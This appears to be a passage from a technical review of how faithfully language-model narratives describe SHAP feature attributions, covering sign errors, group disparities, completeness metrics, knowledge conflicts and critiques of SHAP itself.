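Particular feature values trigger these errors, and some values are more common in one social group than another. Among the Saudi employees in the sample, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. gpt-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in explanations for 37% of women and 70% of men. It did so for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older ones.

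A gap like this could also come from the language model treating the word "female" or a low age differently. To test this, Van den Bulck and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt. One disclosed the person's protected attributes, such as sex, age, race or health, another left them out, and a third swapped one for a different value. The random forests never used these attributes, so the attributes had no SHAP values. If swapping the label changes the narrative, the label is the cause. If it doesn't, but people with different profiles still get different results, the other feature values are the cause.

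Relabelling the young Saudi employees as older barely changed the accuracy of their narratives, which went from 34% to 32%. Among employees matched on the other protected attributes, accuracy was 31% for relabelled young employees and 68% for those who really were older. The gap therefore came from the employees' profiles rather than the age label. The language model applied the same mistaken rule to everyone, but applying it misinformed young employees and women more often.

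Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt can't prevent errors of this kind, and in some cases it made them worse. Without these attributes, gpt-4o-mini replaced values in 20 of 38 cases, compared with 6 of 38 with them, and the accuracy of the values it gave to women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. But for ministral-14b, leaving the attributes out raised sign accuracy for young employees from 69% to 81%.

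After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found 19 significant differences in value, sign or rank accuracy, none of them involving claude-sonnet-4-6 or gpt-4.1. They checked each one for extraction errors. They write that all the differences follow the plausible-falsehood pattern, but their own list marks the mechanism as "unclear" for six of the 19. The differences also don't always favour the same groups. On German Credit with the attributes withheld, for instance, gpt-4o-mini ranked features less accurately for applicants aged 30 or over than for younger ones. (The same study compares which features the narratives mention, a matter for the next section.)

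Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that institutions with less money will give people less faithful explanations, because the most expensive models made the fewest errors. But the price difference seems too small to matter much, since a narrative from claude-sonnet-4-6 probably costs less than one US cent at the prices they list. Privacy is a stronger reason to use a small model, since a lender can run one on its own computers without sending applicants' data to another company.

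### Stored knowledge and supplied facts

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspected that the corrected signs were a case of a more general problem, in which a language model relies on knowledge from its training even when the prompt contradicts it. Results from recent experiments seem to conflict on how serious this problem is.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that current models readily follow false statements in the prompt. He asked 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. If language models always followed the source this closely, plausible falsehoods would hardly occur. But when the model had already given its own answer before seeing the false sentence, the figures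 fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In that condition, all five models he tested kept their own answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones.

In those tests, the language model only had to repeat a name. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) compares copying with tasks that require some interpretation. The models received passages that agreed with their stored knowledge or contradicted it, sometimes implausibly. One passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. The contradictions hardly affected how well the models copied a sentence from the passage. But when the question called for paraphrase or inference, every model did worse with a contradictory passage, even when told to use only that passage. GPT-5.2, added in a later version of the paper, scored about 31 percentage points lower with the implausible passages than with those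 that matched its knowledge.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, found a similar pattern with tables. They built two versions of a football database, one real and one with altered facts such as players' nationalities and clubs' stadiums, and asked 214 matching questions about each. In both versions, GPT-5.4-Mini correctly answered every question that only required looking up one row. When it had to connect several tables, its accuracy was 95% on the real database and 85% on the altered one. When it also had to compare, count or order records, its accuracy fell to 77% and 58%. Wang and Liu read the explanations behind changed answers and found that many justified the answer with real-world facts instead of those in the table.

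The gap does not prove that stored knowledge misled the language model each time. The model may have answered some questions about the real database from memory, without working through the tables, an advantage it would have lost on the altered one. To help separate these explanations, Wang and Liu plan to ask the questions without any tables and to check whether the wrong answers on the altered database match the real facts.

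These results are consistent with each other if conflict does little harm to copying but more to interpretation. Narratives show the same split. A language model can copy a feature's value into the text unchanged, and all five models in the 2026 narrative study copied at least 90% of values correctly on every dataset. To state a direction, a model has to combine a score with a sign convention and a description of the feature, and put the result into words. The parallel is only suggestive, however, because none of the three experiments used SHAP tables.

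The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model follows the source. When Jeripity Venkata told language models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Narrative prompts often combine instructions to report the source with instructions to use outside knowledge. The XAIstories prompt, for example, requires the direction of each contribution and a reason drawn from outside knowledge. Running the same tables with and without the request for reasons would show whether that request leads to more reversed signs.

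Feature names may also trigger plausible falsehoods. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified financial records themselves and then reported how each feature had affected the result. Their reports often contradicted SHAP values computed for the same models, which the paper attributes to associations with the words in feature names. If that also holds for narratives, replacing the names with codes, as Burton and colleagues did, should reduce these falsehoods.

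### Texts that change with the evidence

One way to test whether a language model relies on general knowledge is to replace the evidence completely and see whether the text changes. Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this in *DISSOLVR* for a model that predicts how well a chemical dissolves. Their language model receives SHAP values, decision-tree paths and other details of the prediction model, and writes an explanation for chemists. For each of 30 samples, they generated one explanation from the trained prediction model and another from a randomly initialised copy, using identical prompt templates. A second language model scored how closely the two explanations agreed on a scale from 1 to 5.

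Average agreement was 1.83. It was lowest for the conclusions (1.37) and highest for the range of points covered (2.53). Ramani and colleagues conclude that the explanations are "strictly faithful" to the numbers supplied, because explanations drawn from general chemistry would have stayed much the same.

The result makes it unlikely that the language model ignored the evidence and wrote standard chemistry each time. But a text can change with the evidence and still be wrong. A language model that reversed every sign would write very different explanations for the trained and random models, and every direction in both would be false. In practice, the narratives from reversed SHAP tables matched the altered tables on nearly all ranks and on roughly 70% to 85% of signs, so they must have differed greatly from narratives based on the original tables. Yet up to 31% of their signs contradicted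 the table in the prompt.

Low agreement is also easy to get here, because a random model changes both the prediction and the leading features. A language model could take the names of those features from the evidence, fill in the directions from general chemistry, and still produce two very different texts. Ramani and colleagues report no agreement score for two explanations written from the same evidence, so it is unclear how much of the difference is ordinary variation. Reversing one score at a time would be a stricter test, especially where the new sign goes against what chemists expect. Only the statement about that feature should then change direction.

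At one stage, this system instructs the language model to relate the prediction model's rules to interpretations that fit chemical intuition, which invites plausible falsehoods. At a later stage, it instructs the language model to point out where the prediction model disagrees with the established literature. The later instruction handles surprising scores better, because the reader learns both what the prediction model did and why it looks odd.

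Comparing each claim with the source catches false directions that a test of overall change would miss, and it can also help correct them. He and Martens had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the 100 narratives in their starting set, 30 of which contained errors according to the model's own extraction. The feedback named the feature and the type of error, such as a wrong sign, but did not give the right answer. After two revisions, sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%, and three narratives still contained an error of some kind. Nine still contained errors when another agent spelled out the corrections, though He and Martens ran each version only once with this model. The same extraction step guided the revisions and scored them, so any error it missed would have been left in the text and not counted.

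## Completeness: whether enough is said

Deleting a false statement about a feature makes the narrative sounder, but the reader learns less about the decision. A narrative that contains only true sentences can still give a false impression. To measure completeness, somebody first has to decide what the narrative should cover.

### Complete with respect to what?

A narrative about the German Credit applicant might correctly describe her credit amount, age and housing but omit the loan's duration and her sex. Whether it counts as complete depends on the standard used.

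| Standard | What the narrative has to cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature supplied | all five features in the SHAP table | incomplete (three of five) |
| The top few | the three features with the largest scores | complete |
| Share of total attribution | as much as possible of the summed absolute scores | 83% |
| Whatever would change the prediction | the features that would have to change to make her a bad risk | unknown from the table |

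The supplied list and the top few features are the easiest standards to check, because the prompt contains both. All four standards are much narrower than the "whole truth" of Kulesza and colleagues, which covers the entire system. Even a narrative that mentions all five features would fall far short of describing a random forest.

### The mathematical property of the same name

In the mathematics of feature scores, completeness means something else. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as the requirement that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline:

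φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ = f(x) − φ₀

This is the SHAP equation from the first section, rearranged. The property is also called local accuracy, and it applies to the scores, not to a narrative about them. In the two-feature loan example, the scores of +0.17 and −0.13 add up to 0.04, which is the prediction of 0.34 minus the baseline of 0.30. The table is complete in the mathematical sense, but a narrative that mentions only the credit amount leaves out one of the two scores.

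In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) measure both kinds of completeness. Their system predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and a language model then explains the prediction. For the SHAP scores, they divide the gap between the two sides of the equation by the size of the right-hand side and subtract the result from one. This gives 1.000, as it should for a method designed to satisfy the equation. The narratives score lower on the separate measures used for them, which are described below.

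Satisfying the equation exactly doesn't show that the individual scores are right. Any division of the 0.04 between amount and age would satisfy it, including one that gave age a score of zero. The scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including a case with every feature set to zero, the average case, and a sample from the training data. If a lender compared the applicant with accepted borrowers, whose average output might be 0.20, the scores for the same prediction would have to add up to +0.14 instead of +0.04. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to state their baseline. The same advice applies to narratives, since a reader who is told that the amount "raised" the risk needs to know compared with what.

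### Two rubrics for the supplied features

Zytek and colleagues graded completeness against the supplied list in both of their 2024 papers, but with different rules.

| Score | *LLMs for XAI* | *Explingo* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a feature or the direction of its contribution is missing | a feature is missing |
| 1 | all features described, but without exact feature values or contributions | all features present, but a value or direction is missing |
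| 2 | all feature values given, and all contributions described by direction and by size, in figures or in words such as "slightly" | all features, values and directions present |

A narrative that mentions every feature but leaves the direction of one feature's contribution unclear scores 0 under the earlier rubric and 1 under the later one. The earlier rubric suits loan decisions better, because an applicant can do little with a feature whose direction is unknown. *Explingo* doesn't require narratives to state the size of each contribution, although Zytek and colleagues note that some fields may need it and that users can adjust the rubric.

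*LLMs for XAI* sets no preferred completeness score, because either 1 or 2 may suit a particular audience. A house buyer might only want to know that a large second floor raised the price, while a surveyor might want the floor's area and the amount it added. The averages of 1.422 for GPT-3.5 and 1.700 for GPT-4 therefore don't show which model wrote better explanations. GPT-4's responses were also about twice as long.

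The prompts limited these averages too. One of the five ruled out any mention of feature values or contributions, so a narrative that followed it could score at most 1. Each prompt produced a fifth of the narratives, so a language model that followed every instruction could average at most 1.8, and GPT-4 came close to that. In *Explingo*, by contrast, Zytek and colleagues add completeness to a total grade, so a higher score always counts as better.

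Both rubrics treat all features as equally important. An explanation that leaves out the German Credit applicant's sex (score −0.03) gets the same 0 as one that leaves out her credit amount (score +0.13).

### Coverage of attribution mass

Weighting each feature by the absolute size of its score solves this problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the result SHAP-mass coverage:

coverage = (sum of |φⱼ| over the listed features that the narrative mentions) / (sum of |φⱼ| over all listed features)

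The absolute values of the five scores for the German Credit applicant add up to 0.35. The next table adds her features one at a time, starting with the largest. The last column is the running total of the signed scores, and a positive total points towards bad risk.

| Features named | Coverage | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 37% | +0.13 |
| Credit amount, age | 71% | +0.01 |
| Credit amount, age, housing | 83% | −0.03 |
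| Credit amount, age, housing, duration | 91% | −0.06 |
| All five | 100% | −0.09 |

The model classed her as a good risk. A narrative that names only the credit amount, and correctly states that it counted against her, is perfectly sound and has the highest coverage possible with one feature. But a reader would probably guess from it that the model had classed her as a bad risk. If the narrative adds her age, the two features almost cancel out. Their combined effect favours good risk only when the narrative also includes her housing.

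Coverage can't detect this problem because it ignores the signs of the scores. Naming age alone covers slightly less of the mass (34%) but suggests the correct outcome. Naming the four favourable features covers 63% and accounts for the outcome, but omits the largest score in the table. A narrative with room for only two features could add that her other details together lowered the risk. Their combined score of −0.10 decides the outcome.

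The percentages apply only to the listed features. Cedro and Martens count 11 features in their version of the dataset but publish only some of the scores and no baseline. The scores printed with their sample narrative include the loan's purpose, at −0.03, in place of its duration. If the scores for purpose and duration are both genuine, the list should have at least six features. The original five would then cover 92% of the longer list, and the credit amount alone 34%. The unlisted scores could also raise or lower the running total, so −0.09 may not be the full distance between the baseline and the model's output.

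In *NEURON*, the narratives covered 94.2% of the mass on average, over 30 runs with the patient's data held fixed. The method partly explains the high figure. A program, not the language model, wrote the statements about the main features and put them into the prompt. The prediction model used embeddings, which are strings of numbers that represent a patient's diagnoses and are hard to put into words. Chandrasekaran and colleagues excluded these from the calculation, so a narrative could reach 100% however much they influenced the prediction. They also excluded features with absolute scores below 0.01, but small scores can add up. Thirty features at 0.005 each would together outweigh the credit amount in the German Credit table.

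The researchers compared each narrative with a freshly resampled set of SHAP values instead of the set in the prompt, which may also have lowered the figure. The narratives mentioned nearly the same features from run to run, so most of the variation in coverage probably came from the SHAP values.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts a feature only if the narrative gives its name, value and direction correctly. On this measure, the average fell to 71.8%. The gap can be larger. The invented German Credit narrative in the section on soundness names all five features, so it covers 100% of the mass, but it gives both the right value and the right direction only for age and credit amount, so it scores 40% on the stricter measure. A wrong direction lowers this score just as a missing one does, so the score combines completeness with soundness. The researchers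 also define separate rates for names, values and directions, and these would show which kind of fault caused the drop.

### Omissions that hide a reason

Some features are important to mention even though their scores are small. The German Credit applicant's sex has one of the two smallest scores in her table. A narrative about the top three features would cover 83% of the mass but leave out her sex, so she would never learn that the model had used it. An auditor looking for discrimination would probably care more about that feature than any other. It makes sense to require a mention of such features whatever their scores.

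*How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that such an omission can mislead even when the explanation, a simpler model that imitates the original, matches it perfectly. Suppose a lender's model relies on ethnicity, which the lender's own rules prohibit, and an applicant's postcode and surname together reveal it. An imitation that uses only postcode and surname can then give the same answer in every case without mentioning ethnicity, and people who see it may trust a model they would otherwise reject. The theorem establishes only that such a case exists. But according to the paper, the danger arises whenever the remaining features are enough to reconstruct the prohibited ones, which is common with personal data.

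### What would change the prediction

A refused applicant may care more about what would have changed the decision than about which features had the largest scores. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change, for example that the model would have accepted a loan of 2,000 euros. The features it changes may not be those with the largest scores. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) measures the overlap as the share of features changed by the counterfactual that are also among the top few. If reducing both the amount and the duration of a loan would reverse a refusal, but only the amount is among the top three features, the overlap is 50%. A narrative about the top three would then be complete if judged by scores, but it would omit the duration, which the applicant would also need to change.

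A related test keeps the top features, removes all the others and runs the prediction model again. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives the formula:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top k features)

Both terms are the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, and a lower score is better. In the two-feature loan example, the model put the probability of default at 0.34, so it predicted repayment with a probability of 0.66. If only the credit amount is known, the probability of repayment is 0.50, and the sufficiency score is 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. The feature with the larger SHAP value therefore leaves the model undecided. Keeping only age would give a probability of 0.80 and a score of −0.14. Age has the smaller SHAP value but accounts for the prediction better because it favors repayment.

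This test requires access to the prediction model, so a checker can't run it from a SHAP table alone. The checker also has to decide what removing a feature means, and different choices can give different results.

### What narratives mention in practice

Van den Bulck and colleagues apply the top-few standard to the narratives about adverse decisions described in the previous section. They count how many of the three features with the largest SHAP values each narrative mentions, and separately count how many of the other features it mentions.

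| Language model | Top three, all datasets | Top three, lowest dataset | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.6% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.5% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 14.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 97.0% | 94.7% | 4.8% |
| ministral-14b | 94.3% | 91.0% | 12.7% |

Mentioning a feature is much easier than describing it correctly. gpt-4o-mini mentioned 97% of the top features but got only 71% of directions right. A lender that checked only coverage would miss the direction errors.

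The task was also easy, because the prompt listed the three features and told the language model to explain how each had contributed. The scores therefore mostly measure whether it followed an instruction, and they don't measure how much of the prediction the three features accounted for. The random forest for law students had six features and the one for Saudi employees had 26, so an explanation could get full marks by covering half of the features in the first case and about one in nine in the second.

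Mentioning more features doesn't always improve an explanation. The prompt gave the values of all features but SHAP values only for the top three, so it can't support any statement about how the other features affected the prediction. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 advised a German Credit applicant to consider borrowing less, because the amount requested was nearly double the average among approved applicants. This may be sensible advice, but it doesn't explain the decision, because credit amount was not among the top three features and the language model had no information about which way it had pushed the prediction.

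Some additions are false. When the prompt disclosed students' health, gpt-4o-mini mentioned it in 28% of narratives about students in poor health and 2% of those about students in good health. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, although the random forest had not used it and the prompt said so. Relabelling students in good health as being in poor health raised the share of narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. A test that checks only for the top three features would miss these false additions.

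Van den Bulck and colleagues found 34 significant differences between social groups or prompt versions in what the narratives mention. Half of them involved claude-sonnet-4-6, which had shown no significant differences in accuracy. When race and gender were disclosed, 38% of non-white law school applicants received an assurance in its narratives that these attributes had played no role in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. The share of non-white applicants fell to 10% when the researchers relabelled them as white.

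These disclaimers are true, but they take up space in a text limited to 250 words. Narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for narratives without one. For non-white applicants, the figure was 14.7% when the prompt disclosed protected attributes and 28.0% when it did not. The researchers conclude that disclosure left these applicants with less explanation.

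The loss is smaller than the percentages suggest. Each law school applicant had only three features outside the top three, so the figures amount to 22 and 42 mentions across 50 narratives. Disclaimers probably caused only part of the difference. Disclosure added 15 disclaimers, and narratives with a disclaimer mentioned about 0.4 fewer features on average, which would explain about six of the 20 lost mentions. The lost statements also concerned features without SHAP values in the prompt, so how much they explained is debatable. Still, some mentions were displaced, and the usual completeness score doesn't reflect this because, with the attributes disclosed, all of claude-sonnet-4-6's narratives for law school applicants mentioned all of the top three features.

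### The conflict with brevity

A word limit forces a choice between covering more features and saying more about each. *Explingo* includes a grade for conciseness, which a program computes from the length of the narrative:

- grade = 4, if L ≤ F × Lmax
- grade = 4 × (2 − L / (F × Lmax)), if L is between F × Lmax and 2 × F × Lmax
- grade = 0, if L ≥ 2 × F × Lmax

Here L is the narrative's word count, F is the number of features in the source explanation, and Lmax is the most words per feature that the user considers ideal. In their experiments, Zytek and colleagues set Lmax to 90% of the length of the longest feature description in their sample narratives.

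Suppose there are five features and Lmax is 12, which allows 60 words. A narrative that uses 18 words per feature is 90 words long and gets a grade of 2. F counts every feature supplied, even those the narrative omits. Leaving out two features therefore shortens the narrative to 54 words while the allowance stays at 60, and the grade rises to 4.

The total grade discourages omitting a feature to save words. Zytek and colleagues convert every measure to a scale from 0 to 4, and a missing feature lowers completeness from 4 to 0, which outweighs the 2 points gained for conciseness. But leaving out feature values lowers completeness only from 4 to 2. If dropping values shortens a narrative from 110 words to 60, the narrative gains about 3.3 points for conciseness and loses 2 for completeness, so its total rises. Whether the shorter narrative is better depends on whether the reader needs the values.

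The conflict also appears in the results. With no sample narratives in the prompt, GPT-4o scored a perfect 4.0 for completeness but only 0.85 to 1.06 for conciseness, depending on the wording of the prompt. Adding one hand-written sample lowered completeness to 3.51 but raised conciseness to 3.75. One hand-written sample plus three that the system had generated and graded gave the best total, with 3.80 for completeness and 3.73 for conciseness.

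The samples probably caused some of the loss of completeness. One hand-written sample about house prices mentions a "relatively smaller" living space and its effect in dollars but doesn't give the area, so a language model that copies its style will leave out values too. The system could use generated samples only if they scored full marks for completeness. Much of the conflict therefore disappears when the samples are both short and complete.

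### The case for selecting

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and finds that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that an incomplete explanation can still be useful for a given purpose if it is relevant to the question and tells the listener something new.

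This is a reason to select features, but not to select those with the largest scores. Miller also finds that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. For the German Credit applicant, the natural question is why the model classed her as a good risk instead of a bad one. Her credit amount has the largest score but counts towards bad risk, so it can't answer the question on its own. A better short answer is that her age and several smaller factors outweighed the large amount. This answer names only two features, avoids the false impression that citing the amount alone would give, and tells her that, surprisingly, being young helped her.

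The selection of causes can also distort an explanation. Miller warns that cognitive biases influence which causes people choose, and language models also choose unevenly. In the law school narratives of Van den Bulck and colleagues, undergraduate grades outside the top three appeared in 45% of cases when they were above the average for accepted applicants and in 25% when they were below it. A rejected applicant was therefore more likely to hear about good grades than poor ones, which may soften the news but gives a flattering picture of the application.

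Miller's review is also about everyday explanations, and a borrower who wants to contest a refusal may need more detail than a friend who asks what happened would. Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision, which allows some details to be left out but doesn't specify how to choose them. A lender can avoid part of the problem by attaching to a short narrative the full list of features and the direction of each one's effect, so the applicant can look up what the narrative omits.

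## Whether the feature scores are true to the model

A narrative that matches its SHAP table perfectly can still misdescribe the prediction model if the table does. Anyone who reads a narrative as an account of the model relies on this argument:

1. The text agrees with the scores.
2. The scores agree with the model.
3. Therefore, the text agrees with the model.

Most researchers who grade narratives, including Ichmoukhamedov, Van den Bulck and their colleagues, test whether the text matches the feature scores and assume that the scores match the model.

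Suppose the scores give the right direction for 90% of features, and the language model preserves the direction 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps are right in 85.5% of cases. In another 0.5%, both are wrong and the errors cancel, so the text is right 86% of the time. Comparing the text only with the table would give 95%.

The errors are probably not independent, because language models tend to reverse directions that look odd. The text would be right 95% of the time if every reversal fell on a wrong score, and 85% if every reversal fell on a correct one. A narrative that accidentally corrects a wrong score describes the model more accurately than the table does, but it is still marked down for soundness.

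### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have challenged the second premise since 2023, using models small enough to check by hand. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, here called A and B.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
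| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the top row. When A is 1, the output is 1 regardless of B. Changing A to 0 would change the output to 1.5. This prediction therefore depends on A and not on B.

SHAP gives the opposite impression. The average output over the four rows is 0.75. Revealing A first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, and revealing B then adds nothing. Revealing B first raises it by 0.50, to 1.25, and revealing A then subtracts 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, A scores 0 and B scores +0.25. A narrative stating that B raised the prediction and A made no difference would be perfectly sound with respect to this table.

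Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. This definition applies to models of any size. In their main example, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, the one irrelevant feature scores 0.1719 and the three relevant ones score −0.1198 each. A narrative that ordered the features by score would put the irrelevant one first.

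They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs and is counted even if only one fails, so this figure overstates how common the problem is. Across all inputs, the failure occurs in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature has the largest score in about 0.2%. Trained models are not randomly drawn from all possible functions, so these percentages don't carry over to a credit model.

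Létoffé and colleagues answer the objection that such examples are too simple. They describe models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one without sudden jumps, in which the feature that determines the prediction still scores zero.

### Replies and corrected scores

Some researchers acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its role in scientific discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and rightly reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

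A better defence is that SHAP measures something different. In the two-feature example, B's score correctly reflects that learning B's value, before knowing A, raises the expected output. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature may have no statistical association with the outcome, add nothing to what the other features reveal, leave the best achievable accuracy unchanged, never affect the model's output, or have no causal effect on the outcome. The paper argues that researchers should compare only methods that target the same meaning.

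*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this reply and doubts that a score of zero for a crucial feature could have any meaning that would not mislead a decision-maker. This is a strong point for narratives because, even if the calculation is right, "B raised the prediction" suggests to most readers that B mattered in this case. Few would understand it as a statement about averages over hypothetical inputs.

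The same gap affects advice drawn from a narrative. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score doesn't in general mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a zero score doesn't mean the output is insensitive to the feature. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline and which treat features separately when the model does. For model classes as rich as neural networks, no rule that uses only such scores can guarantee better than random guessing about whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may be informative for a particular model, but a reader can't tell from the scores alone whether they are.

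Some critics want to repair SHAP instead of abandoning it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) trace the flaws to the characteristic function, the rule that gives each set of known features a value. In SHAP, that value is the model's expected output given those features. The replacement function gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, A alone guarantees the prediction and B alone does not, so A's corrected score is 1 and B's is 0.

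Létoffé and colleagues compared feature rankings from nuSHAP, a tool based on this rule, with those from SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured overlap in the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, with most weight on the highest ranks. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data and for another dataset where overlap was about 0.7.

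A drawback of corrected scores for narratives is that they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Fixing more features can never undo a guarantee, so no corrected score is negative, and the scores show only how much a feature helps to secure the prediction. The German Credit applicant could not learn from a narrative based on them that the credit amount counted against her and her age in her favour.

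### Correlated features

To calculate SHAP values, software has to estimate the model's output when some features are unknown, and correlated features make this difficult. Suppose a credit model uses years of work experience but not age. If a 22-year-old's experience is treated as unknown, the software can fill in values typical of people that age. Age then receives a score even though the model never uses it, because age carries information about experience. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises this problem for a related Shapley measure of predictive power, which can give importance to irrelevant features.

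The alternative is to draw the experience value without regard to age. As *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains, features that a model doesn't use then score zero, but the calculation may rely on impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the two versions observational and interventional. For the same applicant and model, a narrative that mentions age could therefore be sound under only one of them.

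Correlation also makes rankings unstable when a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 training runs on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the ratio first in the rest. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

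If equally good models use correlated features differently, no method can give a ranking that reflects each model, survives retraining and puts every feature in order. When two such models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, a ranking that reflects each model has to change between them, so it may not survive retraining. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models reduces these reversals to below 1%, but it reports ties between interchangeable features.

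Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly, so unstable rankings don't show that any one table is wrong. They also rank features by importance across a whole dataset, not in one person's case. And an average over 25 models may not describe the one model that scored the applicant. Telling her that income and the debt ratio carry overlapping information would be better than presenting either as the main reason.

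The way a developer encodes a feature can change its score. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that dividing age into custom ranges can change its SHAP rank. A lender could use this to move age out of the top few features, and a narrative limited to those features would omit age.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use feature scores in their work. Twenty-one had often seen different methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which one method counted bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against the denial.

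The researchers measured agreement between six methods, including SHAP and LIME, by comparing the top k features of each pair:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same direction, and rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position. Suppose SHAP's top three features for an applicant are amount (unfavourable), age (favourable) and housing (favourable), and another method's are age (favourable), duration (favourable) and amount (favourable). Feature agreement is two out of three, sign agreement is one out of three, and rank agreement is zero. Two narratives could each be perfectly sound with respect to the list they were written from and still contradict each other about whether the amount was favourable.

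The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven. They disagreed even more for a model that classified news articles by topic, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the predicted risk for every month of a loan, and the average loan lasts 20 months. For a 12-month loan, the slope is +0.01, because a longer loan would raise the risk, while the SHAP value is −0.08, because this loan is eight months shorter than average. Krishna and colleagues' results on the criminal-justice data partly fit this explanation. Two methods based on slopes agreed closely with each other, as did two that multiply slopes by a feature's value or its distance from a baseline, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other.

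Practitioners have no settled way to choose between methods. In an online study by the same researchers, people in 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When SHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. A language model that receives only one table can't report that another method would have scored the features differently.

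### Deleting features and running the model again

A checker with access to the prediction model can test the scores against it. The sufficiency test in the previous section keeps only the highest-scoring features. A companion test, comprehensiveness, measures how much the output changes when a program removes those features. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, define it as an absolute difference:

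comprehensiveness = |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)|

They also take the absolute value for sufficiency, which ignores the sign of the change. Faithful scores should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. These are the results for the two-feature loan example.

| | Credit amount | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute SHAP value | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Comprehensiveness (feature removed) | 0.14 | 0.16 |
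| Sufficiency (only this feature kept) | 0.16 | 0.14 |

SHAP ranks the amount first, but age does slightly better on both tests. In the example with A and B, the tests clearly contradict SHAP. Removing B, the feature with the higher score, leaves the output at 1, so B's comprehensiveness is zero. Keeping only A also leaves the output at 1, so A has a perfect sufficiency score.

Sufficiency is related to completeness, since both concern whether an explanation covers enough. But a narrative can cover a whole SHAP table and still have poor sufficiency if the table omits features that the model relies on. Comprehensiveness is closer to soundness, because a high value shows that the named features did affect the output. A low value doesn't prove that they had no effect. If income and the debt ratio carry the same information, deleting income may change little because the model can still use the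 ratio. Neither measure checks the direction of a feature's effect, so a narrative that reversed every direction would score the same as a correct one.

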